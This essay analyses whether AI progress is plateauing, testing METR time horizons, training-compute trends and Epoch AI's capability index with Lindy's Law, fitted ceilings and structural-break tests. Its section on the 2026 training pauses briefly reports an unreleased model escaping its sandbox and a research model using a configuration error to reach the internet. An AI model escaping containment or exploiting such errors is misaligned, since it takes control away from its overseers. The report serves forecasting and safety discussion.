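If the data don't show which curve is right, a forecaster needs another basis for prediction. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the sigmoid by Ge and colleagues first in his collection of misidentified sigmoids. He says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. Forecasters who don't understand the process should, he says, assume Lindy's Law, under which a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

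The rule follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age now and T its total duration. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is greater than a + s, which means that a/T is less than a/(a + s). So

P(at least s more years) = a/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it lasts two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The even chance falls at s = 7. (He says seven more years "on average", but this can only be the median. The formula gives long durations so much weight that the mean is infinite.)

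Kwa and colleagues suggest that AI could be transformative at a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Getting there from 16 hours would take 3.4 more doublings, or a little over a year at one doubling every four months. Under the rule, the trend has an 86% chance of lasting that long.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander writes that one should count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's series sped up around 2024, and counting from then makes the trend about two years old. The chance of a change within two years rises from 22% to 50%, and the chance of reaching a one-month horizon on the present trend falls from 86% to 64%. The change could also be a further acceleration, because the rule doesn't predict its direction.

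The rule also gives the lowest chance that growth will soon end just before it does. In 1974, the airspeed record had been rising for nearly 70 years, so the rule would have given about a 3% chance that its growth would end within two years. The last record dates from 1976. This doesn't make the rule wrong, since outcomes given a 3% chance should happen about 3% of the time, but the rule can never provide a warning that growth is about to end.

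The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people look for a plateau when they think they see one or when they know that chips or electricity are running short. Alexander would reply that these people are no longer ignorant and should state their model. For someone without a model, 22% seems a reasonable starting point, but a range of about 20% to 50% better reflects how arbitrary the starting date is.

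### Where the tasks run out

METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current task suite, which has few tasks that long. In June, METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

A rough calculation shows how quickly precision disappears. Assume that the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and that β is 0.86 as before. The fitting procedure sets a model's horizon so that the predicted number of failures equals the actual number. If the model fails a share F of the tasks, its horizon in hours is about

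h = 30 / (e^(10F) − 1)^1.16

| Share of tasks the model fails | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 hours |
| 10% | 16 hours |
| 5% | 50 hours |
| 2% | 170 hours |

The difference between a horizon of 16 hours and one of 50 hours depends on about 11 of the 228 tasks (5%). A few lucky runs or badly designed tasks could account for much of that difference.

The same table can be read as showing how faulty tasks would limit the measured horizon. If faults make 5% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model's horizon will level off at about 50 hours, or at 16 hours if 10% are impossible. METR's usual method lets β differ between models, which would change these figures. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that a person had completed each of the original tasks at least once, but it is harder to confirm that every task in the newer suite is possible. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the newer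 suite's tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

Such estimates are most common for the longest tasks, where they matter most. A statistician who works with METR replied to the LessWrong analysis that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. He recalled being told that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

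Leaving out unreliable values can also flatten the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software market, follows METR's rule of excluding every model whose estimated horizon exceeds 16 hours. The rule is sensible for any single model, but it biases the end of the trend downward, because a model whose true horizon is close to 16 hours is kept if chance lowers its estimate and dropped if chance raises it. A running maximum of the remaining models can also never exceed 16 hours, however capable later models become.

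A flat line near 16 hours on this suite would therefore be weak evidence that AI has reached a limit. Distinguishing a limit of AI from a limit of the suite requires longer tasks, which take many hours of skilled work to calibrate. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For a single one-month task, that would take 668 hours, more than a quarter of the 2,529 hours that went into all the human attempts in the 2025 paper.

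## What do plateaus in training compute show?

A chart of training compute over time can show whether developers have stopped using more of it, but not whether using more would still improve their models. A company may hold training compute steady because it has found a better use for its chips. OpenAI probably did this in 2025, and its models improved while their training compute fell. Even so, people often treat a flat stretch as evidence that more training compute would no longer help.

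### Fivefold growth, with an exception

The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. It has doubled every 5.2 months and risen about 10,000-fold in total. Growth since 2010 was similar, at 4.4-fold a year for notable AI models of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

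Each GPT generation before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than the previous one. On that trend, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*). Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

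Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the dip to a shift towards post-training, the later stages when a model learns skills such as reasoning through problems. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made post-training effective enough for a model to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

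In Epoch AI's illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, with no loss of performance.

The same figures suggest why the dip should be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up post-training tenfold every four months. If pre-training stays at $20 million, the total is then $40 million after four months and $220 million after eight, which is more than before the dip. Post-training is then about 90% of the total, so it can't keep growing that fast unless the whole budget does too. Epoch AI expected growth at that rate to last not much more than a year.

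OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because it required more experiments and training data while competitors were gaining ground. But Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company. Its analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is consistent with Epoch AI's account, but also with the less optimistic explanation that extra pre-training had begun to bring smaller benefits.

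The dip also shows that whether training compute appears to plateau depends on which models a forecaster plots. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 did. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest runs would have increased 56-fold over the same period. The largest models were not always the best, so a forecaster who plotted only the best models would have found something close to a plateau that did not appear among the largest.

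That near-plateau did not slow progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The near-plateau also did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

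Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

### Plateaus caused by missing estimates

In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ by then.

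A running maximum includes only models with an estimate. When the leading developers stop disclosing enough to estimate their compute, the record stays flat until a model with an estimate exceeds it. Suppose these other models use 1/k of the leaders' compute and also grow fivefold a year. They pass the old record after

ln(k)/ln(5) years

The record then rises at its old pace, but stays too low by a factor of k.

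| Leaders' compute relative to models with estimates (k) | Length of the false plateau |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 months |
| 5 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 17 months |
| 100 times | 34 months |

Missing estimates could therefore explain the flat year after Grok 4 if the undisclosed models of 2026 used at least five times as much compute as the largest run with an estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did, but later disclosures could remove the plateau. Poleg, whose chart plots the running maximum of Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026, warns that recent figures are uncertain and may be revised.

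The long-run growth rate is also weak evidence about growth in the past year. If compute had grown fivefold a year for five years and then not grown in the sixth, its average growth over the six years would still be 3.8-fold a year.

Data centres are a better check because they are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of this, the site could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why the record for training compute has stayed flat, although this doesn't show that anyone has used that much capacity for a single run.

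Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total compute available to five leading developers. These can show whether a developer has enough compute for a larger training run, but not how it divides its chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

### What could impose a real ceiling?

Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, better chips and longer runs. Any one of these trends could reach a limit while the others continued. The next table uses Epoch AI's growth rates to estimate how fast compute would grow in each case.

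| Limit | Growth in training compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold a year | 5 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 7 months |
| The largest run takes a constant share of the world's AI chips | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Spending on the largest run stops rising | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

The length of training runs may be the first component of training compute to stop growing. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. Frontier training runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

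The supply of chips is a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of this supply doubles every year, so a share of 1% would become 64% in six years. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the leading companies as a whole. Their compute can grow faster than the total supply for a few years, because they don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, but afterwards it can grow only as fast as chip production does.

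Money may run out sooner. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, which together explain the fivefold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion, more than a quarter of what the industry now invests in a year. It seems doubtful that spending on single runs will keep growing at this rate through 2030 unless AI revenues grow enormously, although the *Trends in AI* dashboard describes present trends as likely to continue through that year.

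Even the last row of the table depends on chips continuing to improve, and they improve in steps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If spending had been constant, compute would have risen in the same steps, with a temporary plateau before each new generation of chips.

Electricity and construction limit how quickly developers can respond. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Compute grows 29-fold in 2.1 years at the present rate, so a company has to order a site long before it knows how much it will need. (A delay this long is also well above the thresholds for overshooting worked out earlier, though companies can plan ahead.)

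Long construction times also give forecasters some warning. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be about a 2.5-fold increase over Colossus 2 in 14 months, whereas fivefold annual growth would require a 6.5-fold increase.

A nine-month run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 28 times as much compute as Grok 4, enough to keep record training compute on its trend until about the middle of 2027. After that, developers would need larger sites or would have to spread a run over several. A slowdown in the late 2020s is therefore plausible, but growth would probably continue at a lower rate rather than stop at a fixed ceiling.

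### The training pauses of 2026

Several companies have also interrupted training for safety reasons while their supply of chips kept growing. In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

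OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

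Anthropic has since begun a longer delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November until at least January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said no security incident had prompted the decision. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not progressed enough by January. Smaller research runs continue and make up for part of the lost time (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026)).

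Pauses of this length would hardly show on a chart of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, an 11-day delay leaves it about 5% below its trend, and a six-week delay about 17% below. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in Epoch AI's growth rate. Compute could also return to its old trend, because construction continues during a pause and a company that starts a run six weeks late may have more chips for it.

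Unlike a single pause, a repeated pause lowers the growth rate. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. If a new model arrived every four months and all progress stopped during the wait, fivefold annual growth would become 4.2-fold. The real effect should be much smaller, since the wait applies to only one use of the new model.

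Regulation could turn an interruption in growth into a ceiling. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would change as safety techniques mature (Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026)). Growth just below these limits would mainly show how quickly regulators raised them. This is only a proposal for now, and it would limit AI's abilities, not its training compute.

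### Does ability level off as compute rises?

To find out whether more compute still helps, one has to plot ability against compute instead of time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and more than 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. Models with the same pre-training compute often have very different scores, because their developers trained them differently afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the level that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of compute:

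q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score, and y₀ + H is the ceiling. The numbers a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. At 10²⁴ operations, about 1/500 of Grok 4's compute, the curve gives 54% on MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

They divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and tested it on the period that followed. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended, so the boundary was rising. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

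The stable results mean that newer models rarely did better than the best earlier ones with the same compute. The results are weaker evidence that the curve is at the right height. At most 100% of models can fall below a curve, so even one that is far too high misses the 98% target by only two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' second measure of error also penalises a curve much less for being too high than for being too low.

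These tests also do not check the ceiling at larger amounts of compute, because Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only where their compute overlapped. They later evaluated 2,400 other models, released up to March 2026. Few of these exceeded the old boundaries except in mathematics, where the gains came mostly from models with the most compute.

In a separate analysis by model size, the boundary moved a long way. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% between the start and the end of the data. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this growth may reflect extra compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text. Still, the early mathematics scores of small models were far below what models of that size could reach.

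Slower growth in compute can also make scores flatten over time, even if the relation between score and compute has not changed. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, a score that follows the same curve takes 1.8 times as long to rise by the same amount. At 1.5-fold a year, it takes about four times as long. Forecasters who plot such a score only against time could mistake a shortage of chips or money for a limit on what compute can achieve.

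### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the main method for training models to reason, lets a model attempt many problems and makes successful approaches more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how far it can improve a given model. They fitted the pass rate R, the share of attempts that succeed, as a function of compute C:

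R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has occurred, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, so B corresponds to the growth rate.

Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) predicted that the pass rate would level off at 64.5%. They then continued training to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the pass rate closely followed the predicted curve. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the pass rate up to 45,000.

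This is a real forecast, and most fitted ceilings are never tested this way, but it may have been an easy one. With B = 2, a run at three times its midpoint has already made 90% of its gain, and doubling the compute takes it only to 97%, so the curve left to predict is nearly flat. The test shows that growth continued to slow as expected, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of ceilings estimated before the midpoint.

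The estimated ceiling still depended heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law to the same data, with the form A − D/C^B, where A is the ceiling and D is a constant. The power law put the ceiling at 100% when they fitted it to data from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards, but at 74% when they started from 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. Their sigmoid fits considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so they could not have produced 100%, but this limit probably made no difference because 64.5% is well inside that range.

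The fitted ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. Using a more precise number format in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that generates answers and the software that learns from them had calculated slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduced the mismatch. So the 52% ceiling came largely from rounding errors, which nobody could have known from the shape of the curve.

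Larger models, longer reasoning, larger batches of problems and a different loss function (the quantity that training minimises) also raised the ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Larger batches slowed early progress but eventually gave better results, so a method that looks worse at first can still have a higher ceiling.

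These effects depend on the rest of the method. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. With the other choices in place, even the more precise number format made little difference to the smaller model, though it still helped the larger one.

A follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), found that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. For earlier stages it also tried a formula without a ceiling:

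R = R₀ + b ln(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, and R₀ is the pass rate at that amount. Both formulas fitted the data with an average R² above 0.99. In mathematics, both gave reliable predictions up to twice the compute used for fitting, but predictions for coding and planning varied more.

Two such different formulas can do equally well because a sigmoid is almost a straight line near its midpoint when compute is on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain is 40 percentage points, the tangent at the midpoint is too high by only 0.3 points at twice the midpoint's compute when B = 1, and by 1.9 points when B = 2. Noise in training could easily hide the smaller gap, so a successful prediction at twice the compute does not necessarily show that there is a ceiling.

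Doubling compute is also a small step for the leading developers, since training compute doubles about every five months at its long-run growth rate. Compute for reinforcement learning has grown much faster, and OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1. Extrapolations tested only up to a doubling or tripling of compute cannot show whether the same ceiling would hold after a tenfold increase, especially if developers improve the training method at the same time.

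## How can a lasting slowdown be tested for?

To test for a lasting slowdown, a forecaster can check whether a curve with a ceiling predicts new results better than one without, and then look for what is causing the ceiling. On Epoch AI's capability index, curves with a ceiling have predicted new results poorly. One fitted to the records up to June 2025 would have looked convincing, but a new model passed its ceiling within six months. The index shows no slowdown up to November 2026.

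### An index without an upper limit

Percentage scores have to slow near 100%, so the test needs a scale with no upper limit, such as Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Globaia, a site that redraws Epoch AI's data, points out that only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

The table lists every model that set a record, using the scores Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026.

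| Model | Release | Index | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.6 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 16 |
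| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | at least 84 |

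The record rose by 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024, and by about 15 a year between September 2024 and June 2026. The early rate is uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Globaia starts its series at 122, possibly because it uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI scores at 121.9. Starting from 122 would raise the early rate to about 6 points a year.

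The spacing of the scale is also questionable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The spacing depends on modelling assumptions, and different assumptions could turn a straight trend into a curve. But they would not change the order of the models, so a long period without a new record would be a warning sign of a slowdown whatever the spacing.

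### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt |
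| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others |
| Broken line | one line, or two with a bend between them |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Here t is the number of years since the first observation. Epoch AI did not allow c to be negative, so the log-augmented line and the quadratic can speed up but not slow down.

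The comparison used expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to an initial cutoff (June 2024 for the capability index) and measured its error on all later results. It then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. This method is closer to real forecasting than the LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data, which predicted single results from all the others, including later ones.

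Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with four versions of each data set. One contained only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third listed the current record for every day. The last connected the records with straight lines, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI tested how stable the ranking was by dropping single observations, or blocks containing a tenth of the daily data. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

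The main conclusions were the same for all four versions. On three measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line. The reasoning split fitted best across those three, with a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on such restricted conditions, but adds that the test has little power because it has only one year of data from before reasoning models.

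The three measures that sped up cover many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent evidence. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement artefact might explain why the index and the time horizon both sped up in 2024.

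The study shows that progress sped up, but it does not test whether progress will level off, because none of the eight curves it compares has a ceiling. Testing that would require including a curve with a ceiling in the same comparison.

### Hindcasts from 2024 and 2025

A logistic curve is awkward for this index because it makes growth proportional to the present level, which is meaningless when the index's zero point is arbitrary. Restricted growth, the curve van Geert fitted to schoolchildren's concepts, avoids this problem because growth depends only on the distance to the ceiling.

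A forecaster could have fitted such a curve in June 2024, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. The five records up to then bend upwards, so on their own they imply no ceiling, and they look like a plateau only next to the steep rise before GPT-4. Epoch AI gives one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo a score of 113. If this score is dated to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the best-fitting restricted growth curve has a ceiling of 128.2. The next table compares this curve with three straight lines.

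| Forecast from June 2024 | September 2024 | December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted growth, ceiling 128.2 | 128.2 | 128.2 | 128.2 |
| Line through all five records | 129.2 | 129.8 | 133.2 |
| 8 points a year from 130 | 131.8 | 133.9 | 145.7 |
| Line through the last four records | 132.6 | 135.6 | 152.6 |
| Actual record | 136.6 | 142.7 | 162.5 |

(Eight points a year is the growth rate that Epoch AI estimated for the period before April 2024, using data back to December 2021.)

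Every forecast was too low, and the one with a ceiling was the furthest off. There was already a warning sign in June 2024. Over the last four records, that forecast's curve went from 1.7 points too high to 1.8 points too low, because growth was picking up again after the point where the curve levelled off.

A year later, a ceiling would have seemed much more plausible. The five records from o1-mini to o3-pro bend downwards, and a restricted growth curve fits them with half the squared error of a straight line.

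| Forecast from June 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted growth, ceiling 150.6 | 148.2 | 149.2 | 150.1 |
| Straight line | 150.5 | 154.6 | 162.6 |
| Actual record | 150.0 | 153.1 | 162.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro exceeded the ceiling in November. The straight line had fitted the past data less well, but its forecast for a year ahead was almost exactly right.

Nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time, because Ho and colleagues published the index's method only in December 2025 and the scores here come from a later edition. Both hindcasts also start in a period of continued growth, so they show that the method can indicate a ceiling that isn't there, but not how quickly it would detect a real one.

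### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new models from leading AI companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Many readers concluded that AI progress had stalled.

Those reports came two months after the record on the index had jumped by 6.6 points and a month before it rose by another 6.0. The prediction of a wall was therefore wrong for AI in general. The narrower claim about pre-training is harder to judge. The record for models without reasoning also kept rising, from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, which was faster than before. But GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI had scaled up pre-training, scored 5 points less than o1, which had come out two months earlier. This is consistent with the view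 that reasoning had become the better investment.

A capability index measures the combined effect of all methods, so it can't settle a dispute about a single one. The reports may have been largely right about pre-training and still been a poor basis for predicting how good the next models would be.

### What a handful of points can show

Information criteria would not have exposed the false ceiling of June 2025. AIC, which Krakauer used for single benchmarks, adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds ln(n), where n is the number of points. With fewer than eight points, ln(n) is below 2, so BIC is more lenient than AIC, despite its reputation for strictness. For the five records up to o3-pro, AIC favours the ceiling by 1.6 and BIC by 2.0. The small-sample correction to AIC cannot help, because the curve's four parameters are too many for five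 records and the formula would divide by zero.

A structural-break test asks whether two lines fit so much better than one that chance is an unlikely explanation. If S₁ is the squared error of the single line and S₂ that of the two lines together, the test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

For the 18 records in the table, with a break between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, S₁ is 167 and S₂ is 19, so F is about 54. If the analyst had fixed the date of the break in advance, chance alone would produce an F above 3.7 only 5% of the time. Choosing the date after seeing the data roughly doubles this threshold, but 54 is still far above the doubled value. With only the five records available in June 2024, the threshold would have been about 200, so the test could hardly have detected a break.

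Even a clear break can be hard to date. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If the segments of a fitted line have to meet, the line can't jump, so it may bend early to fit a later jump in the data. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

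More data points help a great deal. With all 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the trend bends slightly upwards, and restricted growth fits best with no ceiling. Ceilings below about 220 fit clearly worse, by the criterion used earlier for 95% intervals. At 14 points a year, the record would take about four years to rise from 162.5 to 220. However, this excludes only a gradual approach to a lower ceiling. If growth can continue at full speed and then stop abruptly, as on the most extreme Richards curves, the records are compatible with any ceiling above the latest record.

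### How long without a new record?

Forecasters often begin to suspect a plateau when no model has set a record for some time. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median time at the top since February 2024 as about seven weeks. If records arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of waiting longer than w weeks is then

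P(wait > w) = 2^(−w/7)

This is 0.28 for 13 weeks and 0.08 for 26 weeks. But companies may release models in clusters, to answer a competitor or to coincide with an event, which leaves longer gaps between clusters. The next table shows the effect of this by comparing three cases, each with a median wait of about seven weeks. In the clustered case, half the waits average 5 weeks and the other half average 25. In the regular case, the waits vary by about half their average.

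| Wait longer than | Independent | Clustered | Regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 26 weeks | 0.08 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |

The waits between records have been fairly regular. The 16 completed waits since Claude 3 Opus average 52 days, with a standard deviation of 25 days. If records arrived independently, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. Half a year without a record would therefore be stronger evidence of a change than the simple formula implies.

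However, the wait for a new record also depends on how far ahead the last one was. The two longest waits, 96 and 104 days, followed the two largest jumps, by o1-mini and o1. If the trend rises 14 points a year, a model 7 points above it can stay at the top for about six months without any slowdown.

The timing of the calculation also matters. If arrivals are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 waits exceeds 26 weeks is 72%. A forecaster who does the calculation only once a long wait is under way should therefore not be very surprised by a probability of 8%.

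How much a long wait for a new record should change a forecaster's mind depends on what she believed before. If records arrive independently with a median wait of seven weeks, every seven weeks without a record doubles the odds that growth has stopped. A forecaster who started at 5% would be at 41% after 26 weeks. A slower pace is harder to distinguish from an unchanged one than a complete stop is. If the median wait had doubled to 14 weeks, the probability of waiting more than 26 weeks would be 0.28, so such a wait raises the odds of this slower pace only 3.6-fold.

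Waiting times ignore the size of each gain. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, and a series of such small records would hide a severe slowdown. A better test compares new records with the range in which Epoch AI expects 90% of them to fall. The bottom of this range reaches 162.5, the level of Claude Fable 5, on 17 September 2026. The record would have taken 14 weeks to drop below the range if growth had stopped in June, and about seven months if growth had halved. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubled pace became detectable within two to three months. A halved pace is harder to detect because it changes the slope by only half as many points a year as doubling does.

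### What a ceiling predicts and a pause does not

A longer record can show that growth has slowed, but not whether it will resume. A forecaster who wants to know that needs evidence that would look different if growth had reached a ceiling than if it had only paused.

| Evidence | If there is a ceiling | If there is a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A limit that continues to apply | An interruption that can end |
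| Harder tests | Scores flatten there too | Scores may keep rising |
| Inputs | They grow while results stall | They often stall as well |
| After a disturbance | The quantity returns to the old level | Growth continues from the new level |

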